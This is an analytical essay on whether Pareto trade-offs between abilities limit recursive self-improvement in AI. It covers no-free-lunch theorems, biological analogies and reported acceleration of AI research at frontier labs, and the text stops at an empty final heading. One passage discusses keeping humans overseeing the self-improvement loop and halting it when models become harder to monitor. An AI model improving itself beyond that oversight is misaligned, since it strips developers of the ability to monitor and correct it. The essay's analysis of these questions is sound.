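# Do Pareto trade-offs limit recursive self-improvement in AI systems?

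## Pareto fronts and recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which are in turn better at producing the next ones. AI companies already do a weak form of this, with people directing the work. Researchers disagree about how far the process can go, and one proposed limit comes from biology. The argument is that living things cannot get better at everything. Past some point, a faster animal is weaker and a hardier microbe grows more slowly. If the abilities of AI systems conflict in the same way, repeated self-modification would eventually produce systems that are better at some things and worse at others, rather than better all round.

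### Pareto improvements and fronts

The terms for describing such conflicts are named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Suppose three designs for an AI system are scored out of 100 on writing code and planning experiments. A scores 60 on both, B scores 80 on code and 50 on planning, and C scores 55 on both. Going from C to A is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one objective better and none worse. A therefore dominates C, and someone who cares only about these two tasks has no reason to keep C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B is 20 points better at code but 10 points worse at planning, so the choice between them depends on what the user wants. The Pareto front is the set of designs for which no Pareto improvement exists, which here is A and B.

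A design x with scores f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) on k objectives dominates another design y when fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i and fᵢ(x) > fᵢ(y) for at least one i.

A falling score is weak evidence that a system has reached a front. If the developer in this toy case goes from C to B, coding rises by 25 points and planning falls by 5. The problem did not force that loss, because A was available and scores higher than C on both. Averages can mislead in the other direction by hiding a loss. Going from A to B lifts the mean score from 60 to 65 while planning drops by 10.

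The front also depends on which objectives are included. If we add a third task on which C scores 90 and A scores 40, C is back on the front. With many objectives, dominance becomes rare. If scores on k tasks were independent, a randomly chosen design would dominate another with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is one in four for two tasks and about one in a thousand for ten. So the claim that a system is on a Pareto front means little unless we also know the number of objectives and roughly how correlated the scores are.

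The answer also depends on which front is meant. Physics, mathematics and the available resources fix the attainable front, whatever the method of search. For example, no lossless compressor can shorten every file, because there are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. A compressor that shortens some files must lengthen others.

The reachable front consists of the best combinations that developers, or evolution, can reach from the present design by the kinds of change available, such as single mutations or code edits. Suppose every single edit to A that helps coding hurts planning. Engineers who make one edit at a time, and keep only the edits that do no harm, are stuck at A. But a better design D at (85, 65) may exist two edits away, where each edit does harm alone but the two together help. A is then on the reachable front but well inside the attainable one. A bigger rewrite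 or a fresh training run might reach D. Most experiments can locate only the reachable front, because locating the attainable one takes a proof or a physical argument.

### Trade-offs, diminishing returns and ceilings

Trade-offs, diminishing returns and ceilings are different limits, though people often call any slowdown a trade-off. In a trade-off, improving one objective requires worsening another. For example, from scores of (60, 60) on two objectives, the best available changes lead to (65, 57) or (56, 66). Under diminishing returns, neither score falls, but each gain is smaller or takes more effort than the last. Rounds of equal effort might raise the scores from (60, 60) to (70, 70), then (75, 75), then (77.5, 77.5), and every step is a Pareto improvement. At a ceiling, no amount of effort produces a further gain.

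Diminishing returns don't always lead to a ceiling. If the gains keep halving, as in that series, they add up to 20 and the scores never pass 80. If the gains on an open-ended scale are instead 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on (10 divided by the round number), their sum grows without limit, though more and more slowly. The first few rounds look similar in both cases, so a flattening curve alone is not enough to infer a ceiling, let alone a trade-off.

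A benchmark score can stop rising because the test has a maximum, even if the model keeps improving. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems went from about 20% on this benchmark in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

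Most researchers worry about other limits before trade-offs between abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists seven possible bottlenecks on the way to AI that outperforms large organisations of people. One is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Growth models of self-improvement also depend on these diminishing returns. Another is an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems which learn from human concepts cannot form new ones, which would limit how capable any single system could become. None of the seven is a conflict between one ability and another. The list is not meant to be complete, so this omission is only weak evidence against trade-offs as a limit, but it does mean that the case for them needs a separate argument.

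### From Good's argument to the present loop

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea of a self-improving machine its classic form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

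Good defines his machine as one that surpasses every human at every intellectual task, so its Pareto dominance over humans is assumed rather than argued for. The short form of his reasoning also leaves open whether a successor could be better in most respects but worse at designing machines. The intelligence explosion continues only if each generation is at least as good at design as the one before, so a trade-off that reduced this ability would stop it.

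Companies disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" now covers. AP's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some count any contribution of AI to improving models, while others count only AI that does so fully autonomously. Anthropic uses the strict sense, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, and writes that "we are not there yet". Genewein and colleagues use the broad sense and think weak self-improvement loops are arguably already running. The broad sense suits a question about limits, because a conflict between abilities would matter whether or not people were directing the improvement.

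Today the self-improvement loop consists mostly of engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates engineering tasks, such as coding an experiment or fixing bugs, from scientific ones, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve computing power. AI has advanced further on the engineering tasks. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Models also write and revise agent scaffolds, the programs around a model that supply its prompts, tools and memory.

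AI systems are further along in running experiments than in choosing them. In one Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

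Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news site's brief on the company's stock-market filing, reports that the figure was over 90% for September 2026. According to the same filing, the daily code contribution per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The gain in productivity is likely much smaller, since Anthropic warned when the multiple was eight that counting lines almost certainly overstates it.

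Leading research is a harder test than writing code, and Anthropic began publishing a measure of it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that "leading" means completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. The share had been about zero in February. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

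The best outside evidence on whether this makes AI improve faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which an independent evaluator spent eleven weeks examining the company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

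The assessment has another drawback for the question of trade-offs. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its public part centres on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Such an index can climb twice as fast while one of its components falls, just as the mean score rose between A and B. The figures are good evidence that the loop is running and speeding up, but they do not show whether every ability is improving.

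### When a trade-off would limit the loop

A trade-off limits recursive self-improvement only if the system is near a Pareto front, the front does not move outward, and the objective that gets worse is one that further self-improvement depends on.

Condition (a) fails for a system like C, which can still make joint gains. The relevant front is the reachable one, because a better design doesn't help a developer if no available change leads to it. A model that gets better at coding but worse at planning may be at that front, or its developers may have chosen B when they could have chosen A.

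Condition (b) is harder to meet in AI than it sounds, because the resources that help determine the attainable front keep growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. New methods can also shift the front, and AI research aims to find them, so a system that improves itself through AI research can shift its own limits. Good saw this possibility when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A slow-moving front would still matter, because a system that has caught up with it can make joint gains only as fast as the front moves.

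Condition (c) is the easiest to forget. The compressor that must lengthen some files lengthens mostly random noise, which nobody wants to compress, so this mathematically certain trade-off hardly affects its users. Similarly, a model that got worse at poetry while getting better at debugging would be a poorer model, but it would still work perfectly well in the self-improvement loop. The loop needs the work that Toner and colleagues describe: code that runs, hypotheses worth testing, and sound judgement about results.

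Judgement does seem to be the weak spot. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recounts a study in which models attempted research questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the scientists who had submitted the papers graded the attempts. The models could do the engineering, but they failed at choosing hypotheses and did not start over when an approach clearly wasn't working. This could slow recursive self-improvement considerably, but it is not evidence of a trade-off, because judgement would have to get worse as a result of another ability improving, not just lag behind.

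People can also set conditions for the loop to continue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs commit to stop at agreed limits until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Under such a rule, labs would halt the loop if a model became more capable and harder to monitor, even if its research skills were intact.

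Biology provides the longest record of repeated improvement under several demands at once. Natural selection has worked on living things for more than three billion years, and most organisms have to feed, grow, resist damage and reproduce with the same body. If joint gains run out, species should show signs of it, such as clustering between archetypes, the combinations of traits that are best at a single task. But Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems, unlike humans, have rapid and fine-grained access to their own designs. This weakens the comparison, because a lineage changes by mutation and every intermediate form has to survive, whereas an engineer can discard half a system and leave it broken for a week. A trade-off that constrains a species may therefore reflect only the limits of what mutation can reach.

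## The case that trade-offs will limit self-improvement

### Many kinds of intelligence

The idea that abilities must conflict reached a wide audience in April 2017, when Wired published *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly (2017) objects to the usual picture of intelligence as a single scale that runs from small animals through human geniuses to machines. He compares it to the old ladder of evolution, with humans on the top rung. Every living species has some three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people. Similarly, nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it does poorly at most other mental tasks. Kelly expects artificial minds to be uneven in the same way.

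In the previous section's two-dimensional example, a developer could go from C to A and gain on both dimensions, so having many dimensions does not alone create a limit. Kelly therefore adds a maxim from engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." On this view, a general-purpose mind would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs but worse at each than the proper tool. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium, he supports this with the history of machinery. Machines as a group outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything. He expects advanced AI to branch into many new kinds of mind, as animals branched into new forms about 540 million years ago, in "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion".

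Kelly offers the maxim as a rule for everything "made or born", but he doesn't measure how close AI systems are to the point where it starts to limit them. He also lists kinds of mind that might exist, including one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a yet greater one. That is recursive self-improvement, and it could happen even if those minds were bad at unrelated tasks, such as remembering where acorns are buried. Elsewhere he suggests that every dimension of intelligence has a maximum and asks why humans couldn't already have reached it. This would be a ceiling rather than a trade-off, and he gives no evidence of where it lies.

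### Hoel's "No Free Lunch principle"

In July 2017, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel built on Kelly's argument with a more general one, in an essay he later revised. He traces the whole disagreement to a choice between two frameworks. In the "deistic" framework, intelligence is a single scale running from rocks to near-omniscience. In the "evolutionary" framework, which Hoel prefers, intelligence is adaptation to a small part of the space of all possible problems, much as a species is adapted to a niche.

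He grants that superintelligence has a workable definition, though a definition does not show that anyone can build it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence as performance summed over all computable problems, with simpler problems weighted more heavily. A superintelligence would be anything that scores extremely high. Einstein would score low, because people are terrible at most of these problems, such as spotting two matching pixels on a screen.

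Hoel imagines a superorganism that beats every species in that species' own niche. It would have to stand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade, divide faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He argues that we can define such a creature but evolution could never produce it. He also makes a stronger claim, that a gain in fitness in one environment probably always reduces fitness in others. Because environments keep changing, no species is ever finished and evolution has no end state.

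Hoel then applies the argument to minds. He argues that no single brain or network will play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers, because adapting a network to one task makes it worse at another. As evidence he cites the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well at a second, and a study in which no program tested played well across a whole range of computer games. Even if someone built a passable generalist, he adds, specialists that had given up some abilities to maximize others would outcompete it.

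The superorganism is a much more demanding target than a Pareto improvement. In the toy case, a design that matched A at planning and B at coding would score 80 on code and 60 on planning. D, at (85, 65), beats that on both, though a developer who knew only A, B and C might well call such a design impossible. Being able to imagine a superorganism doesn't show that one can exist, because that depends on where the attainable front lies.

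### The theorem behind the name

Hoel took the name of his principle from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Its setting, as *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates it, is a finite set X of candidate solutions, a finite set Y of possible scores, and every function f from X to Y. Each function is one possible problem. A search algorithm checks candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the scores it has seen to pick the next. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any number of checks m, each sequence of scores is equally common over the whole set of problems:

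Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a₁) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a₂)

Any performance measure that depends only on the scores found must therefore have the same average for both algorithms. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) points out that, as a result, no algorithm beats random search on average.

For example, suppose the goal is to find a 1 among three points, a, b and c, each of which scores 0 or 1. There are eight possible functions, and the table shows how many checks two search orders need for each.

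| Scores at a, b, c | Checks in order a, b, c | Checks in order c, b, a |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never succeeds | never succeeds |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both orders need 11 checks in total for the seven solvable functions. A search that chose each point based on earlier results would also need 11, because exactly half of the functions consistent with those results have a 1 at whichever point it checks next.

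Because the totals are equal, an algorithm that is faster on one function must be slower on another. So if every possible function counts as an objective, all of these algorithms, including random search, are on the Pareto front. A system on that front may therefore still have useful improvements left to make.

The standard objection is that nobody needs to solve every possible problem. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, argues that an AI has to perform well only in our universe, which is far from random, and can perform badly in universes that don't exist. Suppose that scores in the tiny case never fall from a to c. Only four functions remain: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Starting from c is now at least as fast as starting from a on all four and faster on two, so it is a Pareto improvement.

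Igel and Toussaint explain in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that when all functions in a set are equally likely, algorithms still tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a function's scores among the points always gives a function in the set. The four functions above fail this test because they include (0, 0, 1) but not (0, 1, 0). Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions in the three-point case above pass. With ten points, 2,047 of roughly 10³⁰⁸ sets pass.

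Such counts don't show which problems people face, but Igel and Toussaint also report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that problem classes relevant in practice are unlikely to meet the theorem's condition. In engineering, similar designs usually perform similarly, and shuffling the scores among designs would destroy that pattern. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds no such theorem outside a few extreme cases.

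*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that a self-improving system could not discover the structure of its world by itself, starting from nothing. Suppose a function has 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, and its values at three inputs are known. The 19¹⁶ functions that fit those values divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for any new input, so a learner with no prior leaning is right one time in 19. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because learning which learning method to use is itself a learning problem, to which the same count applies. This is probably the version of the theorem most relevant to recursive self-improvement, since it rules out bootstrapping from total ignorance. But no AI system starts there. Current models already have biases that suit this universe, and their successors can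 inherit them.

In the same paper, Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal learner that considers every program that might have produced the data and favours those that are short given the information already available. They prove that a rival can predict better than this learner only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. In this idealized setting, then, a specialist's whole advantage is prior knowledge, which a generalist could also receive. However, no computer can run the ideal learner, and the proof does not cover the advantage a specialist may have when memory and time are limited.

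### What is left of the principle

Hoel accepts the standard objection that the theorems cover all possibilities without weighting them by how likely they are. He treats the mathematics as one concrete example of a wider principle that applies to evolution, learning and engineering. This protects the principle from the objection, but it also means the theorems no longer prove the principle, which now needs other support.

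*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on an AI forum, argues that the existing theorems are uninteresting because an AI needs to do well in most environments, not all. It raises the possibility that a stronger restrictive theorem is true, and describes a hypothetical world where such a theorem would hold. Suppose AI systems have social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored up to 100, and their overall power is the product of the three scores. Suppose also that building (10, 10, 10) takes as much effort as building (100, 5, 5). The generalist's power is 1,000 and the specialist's is 2,500, so a developer should build the specialist.

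Joining two specialists would avoid this unless they combine badly, so the post also assumes that (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combine into only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205. If each kept its strength, the pair would score (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. The model's case for specialists depends almost entirely on how badly different abilities work together. The post offers no evidence for its numbers, and its author is still convinced that general intelligence is possible.

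*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the principle precise under narrower conditions. It concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which developers train a model on problems whose answers a program can check. It treats the model as a mixture of fixed strategies, each with some chance of solving each problem, and training as a change in how often the model uses each strategy. Under these assumptions, every change that helps on some problems hurts on others if and only if some set of positive weights on the problems gives every strategy the same weighted sum of its chances of solving them.

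For example, suppose one strategy solves two problems with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another solves them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, both strategies total 1.0, so using either more often must hurt performance on one problem. If the model learns a third strategy with probabilities 0.95 and 0.9, the condition no longer holds, and shifting towards the new strategy helps on both problems. So a trade-off can hold exactly for a fixed set of strategies and disappear when the model learns a new one. Hoel's principle would require the stronger claim that new strategies always have drawbacks of their own, which neither theorem proves.

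The remaining claim is that a system with limited memory, computing power and training time must leave some possible tasks undone. This is true, but it doesn't establish how good the system can become before tasks that matter start to conflict. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a 2017 reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that their evidence concerns the constraints on biological brains. Hoel himself told a reader that he does not deny that the landscape of intelligence has hills and slopes, only that it has a single highest peak. Even without such a peak, a system could still improve a great deal.

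Hoel has also changed his mind about how far AI will get. In a later note to the essay, he stood by the principle and still thought true superintelligence impossible, but he conceded that single agents now do very well across multiple tasks and said he expected human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime. In 2017 he had called the existential threat from AI radically overblown, but in EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* he argues that people need to treat AI as an existential threat. In September 2026 he published an essay subtitled "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines". These warnings are consistent with believing that no machine can be best at everything, since a machine could be dangerous long before that. But they are hard to reconcile with using the principle as a reason not to worry about recursive self-improvement.

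### Does general intelligence exist?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated scope of tasks. On this definition, calling a system intelligent means little until someone names the tasks. Chollet writes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", because it is specialized for the range of problems humans encounter.

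Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further on a podcast in December 2025. He said that general intelligence does not exist and that our own apparent generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, where people lack the memory to search many lines of play and machines beat them easily.

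Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines, idealized computers that can carry out any computation, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747 than he was by how badly people play chess.

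Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that finite systems specialize, but Hassabis is describing what an architecture could learn with ample resources, while LeCun is describing what a brain does with the resources it has. A trade-off could arise in practice only in LeCun's case, and even there, people's poor play at chess is not evidence of one unless it is shown that they could play better only by giving up something else.

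Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues gave the fuller argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that a system that devotes finite energy to a few tasks should outperform one that spreads it over many, and that as the number of tasks goes to infinity, the share for each goes to zero. They add the ecologists' point that a generalist organism has traits for several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. In machine learning, they point to negative transfer, in which training on one task harms performance on another because the two compete for the same parameters or pull them in opposite directions. Their example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict protein structures. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could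 beat such a specialist at that task.

The budget argument is the strongest part of the case, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. But it assumes that tasks share little, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks together can help. It also compares systems at one moment, on a fixed budget. Suppose a generalist divides its computing power equally among 100 unrelated tasks. If effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then in two years the generalist will have as much for each task as a specialist devotes to it today. The specialist will have moved ahead by then, so the generalist may never catch up, but it will have improved at all 100 tasks.

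Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a broad system could match the specialists if it contained them, for instance by sending each query to a dedicated part of the model. They recommend building systems this way, and they want an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Their argument counts against a single uniform network being best at everything, but it is fully compatible with a self-improvement loop run by a team of specialized models.

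### What this view predicts

If trade-offs limit recursive self-improvement, each round of gains should be narrower than the last. Early versions would improve at nearly everything, while later ones would improve at fewer tasks and get worse at more, even when developers tried to prevent the losses. Smaller gains alone would not show that trade-offs are the limit, because diminishing returns also produce them. A single loss would not show it either, because a system can get stuck on the best front it can reach from its current position even when a better one exists. *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization* (2026) describes this danger for learning systems, in which behaviour that is efficient at each step can cut off paths to better results. *HarnessPro* (2026) provides an early counterexample: later rounds of an agent's self-revision raised its success rate and cut its costs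 together, though these are only two objectives.

If this view is right, specialists should also outperform generalists. A fair test would give both the same computing power and data, since a big general model that beats a small specialist may just have had more of both. For trade-offs to limit self-improvement, the specialist's lead must persist as computing power and data increase, and it must appear in the skills that AI research uses. A lead in protein folding would support Goldfeder and colleagues, but it wouldn't show that trade-offs limit recursive self-improvement.

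Finally, abilities should be negatively correlated near the frontier, so that among the best systems of a given size, a higher score on one task goes with a lower score on another. Among weak and strong systems together, scores on different tasks can still rise together because some systems are better overall. Researchers who test this prediction have to choose systems carefully, because selecting them by total score can create a negative correlation even if the two abilities never conflict. For example, if they keep only models whose scores on two tests add up to at least 150, a model with 60 on one test must have at least 90 on the other.

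The negative correlation between abilities also gets weaker as the number of abilities grows. If k abilities have equal variance and a fixed total, their average pairwise correlation is −1/(k − 1). That is −1 for two abilities but only about −0.11 for ten, which could easily be missed in a comparison of a few dozen models.

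## The case that engineered systems escape biological trade-offs

Most of Kelly's and Hoel's evidence comes from living things, whose intelligence has drawbacks that a machine's need not have. Supporters of the opposing view accept that trade-offs exist, but they argue that the ones we see in animals come from what animals are made of and how mutation changes them. If so, those trade-offs are weak evidence about the limits of systems that people, or other AI systems, design.

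### What a brain has to pay for

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a 2017 reply to both writers, concedes Kelly's maxim that nobody can optimize every dimension. But it rejects the further claim that no AI could far exceed people on the dimensions that matter for predicting and influencing the world. It argues that human brains are far from the best possible compromise between mental abilities, because many of the trade-offs they make have nothing to do with thinking.

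Several of the trade-offs are physical. A bigger brain uses more energy and gives off more heat, and it has to fit through a birth canal that can't widen much in an animal that walks upright. Smaller, denser neurons seem to help with complex information, but human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which their ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals, open at random often enough to cause misfiring. Other trade-offs are social. Our ancestors lived in groups, where they could benefit from being likeable as well as from being right, so people evolved biases that help them get along but make their reasoning less accurate.

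The post then uses Hoel's own principle against him. If being better at one skill means being worse at others, an AI can make room for research ability by giving up the many skills that human brains need only for staying alive and reproducing. This is a good argument against treating the human brain as a ceiling, but a weaker one about later rounds of self-improvement, because a system can shed its useless abilities only once.

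Machines also have limits that no redesign can avoid. A reader of the post points out that sorting by comparison takes a number of steps proportional to at least n log n, or about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case for a million items, and that a machine can learn only so much from a fixed set of noisy data. But these limits cap performance on single tasks rather than create trade-offs.

### Abilities that rise together

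Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, mostly linked so that pushing one up pulls others down. According to the post, however, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern known since Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Savants, who combine one extraordinary skill with serious difficulties elsewhere, are rare. Some people with savant skills function well in general, which would be hard to explain if the skill always required a loss elsewhere.

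The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. People with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, even though every household must divide a limited income. Suppose that each person's scores on two tests are g + s and g − s, where g is overall capacity and s is how the brain divides it. Changing s then raises one score by as much as it lowers the other. But if g and s are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1 across people, the two scores correlate at (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. So the positive correlation shows that people differ more in overall capacity than in how they divide it. It doesn't show that a given brain could get better at one thing without getting worse at another. The well-functioning savants are better evidence, although they may have lost something that nobody tested.

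The post also argues that an artificial system could make some trade-offs temporary. If a good memory interferes with creative thinking, a person can't temporarily reduce it, but an AI system might be able to switch its modules on and off, or adjust how they interact, to suit the task. In the first section's toy case, a system that could run as either A or B would match the better of the two on each task, though it would have to store both modes and recognize which one to use. Switching would help less with work that needs both abilities at once, such as revising an experiment's design while writing the code for it.

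### Improving on evolution

If an animal lacks some useful trait, either the trait has a hidden drawback or evolution failed to find it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) offers a way to tell these cases apart. The paper is about human enhancement rather than AI, but its method applies to any claim that a biological limit is a general one. The method begins with the evolutionary optimality challenge, which asks of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" The paper describes three kinds of good answer.

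Sometimes the trade-off has changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and around 60% in newborns. Extra mental energy that required extra calories could have been harmful on balance when food was scarce, but it would benefit people with plenty of food. Similarly, caesarean sections have loosened the limit that the birth canal sets on the size of a baby's head.

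Selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants and relatives, but people sometimes value other things. A person might gladly accept fewer children in return for greater mathematical ability. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the chapter, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest that people might benefit from being better at abstract symbols even if that left less of the cortex for smell or navigating by landmarks. The trade-off would remain, but most people would lose little that they care about.

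In other cases, evolution could not produce the trait or has not had time to. Bostrom and Sandberg doubt that cells could ever make diamond tooth enamel, a titanium skeleton or fast silicon chips. Evolution can also get stuck. Losing the appendix would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more prone to dangerous infection, so selection may keep it from gradually disappearing. Genes with antagonistic pleiotropy, which help one trait and harm another, can trap a species in the same way. Even helpful mutations spread slowly. One that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years in humans, to go from 0.01% of the population to half of it.

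Engineers are free of many of these restrictions. Bostrom and colleagues note that an engineer can start with a goal and work backwards, but they also warn that an apparently easy improvement is likely to have a hidden drawback if none of the three answers to the challenge fits. They add that evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still cannot do with modern technology.

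We can ask the same question about an AI system that improves itself. If a change would make the system better all round, why didn't the previous round of improvement find it? The new round may, for example, have more computing power, new data or a method that nobody had thought of. If each round has the same resources, aims and methods as the last, all-round improvements should become rarer. So the argument explains how AI could pass limits that hold for animals, but these improvements will continue only if resources, aims or methods keep changing between rounds.

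### How much generality costs

Later in 2017, François Chollet argued in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialized. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the no-free-lunch theorem, and Yudkowsky replied that even in a random universe generality is "not all that expensive".

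His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. A specialist always gives heads a probability of 0.73. A more general method, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 0.5 and updates after each flip, giving heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. To measure the difference, suppose each forecast receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) points, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

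| 100 flips containing | Specialist's cost | Cost of Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 73 heads | 84 | 87 |
| 7 heads | 179 | 41 |

The specialist still does better on its own coin, so switching to Laplace's rule is not a Pareto improvement. But the switch makes the score only 3 points worse on that coin and 138 points better on the other, which shows that a trade-off can exist and still be too small to matter. However, Laplace's rule needs only two running totals, so the example leaves out competition for memory and computing power. It therefore doesn't answer Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that specialists win on a fixed budget, which is about that competition.

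Yudkowsky also argues that limits seen in biology need not apply to engineered systems. No animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, yet people build skyscrapers and cars. Chollet had suggested that it may be no coincidence that people with very high IQs suffer more from certain mental illnesses, which looks like a trade-off between intelligence and stability. Yudkowsky replies that any biological system tends to break down outside the range in which it evolved. He would expect the same problems in exceptionally clever chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are clearly not at the limit of intelligence.

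Yudkowsky's main example from AI is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days, without any human games, and far surpassed human players. It shows that the skill humans reach after centuries of effort can be far from the limit. But it played only Go, so it can't show whether one system can keep improving at many things. Yudkowsky is more convincing when he rejects arguments of the form "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, but a heat-resistant suit won't protect anyone near it. Similarly, a proof that trade-offs must limit AI at some point doesn't show that the limit is anywhere near today's systems.

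### Random changes in many dimensions

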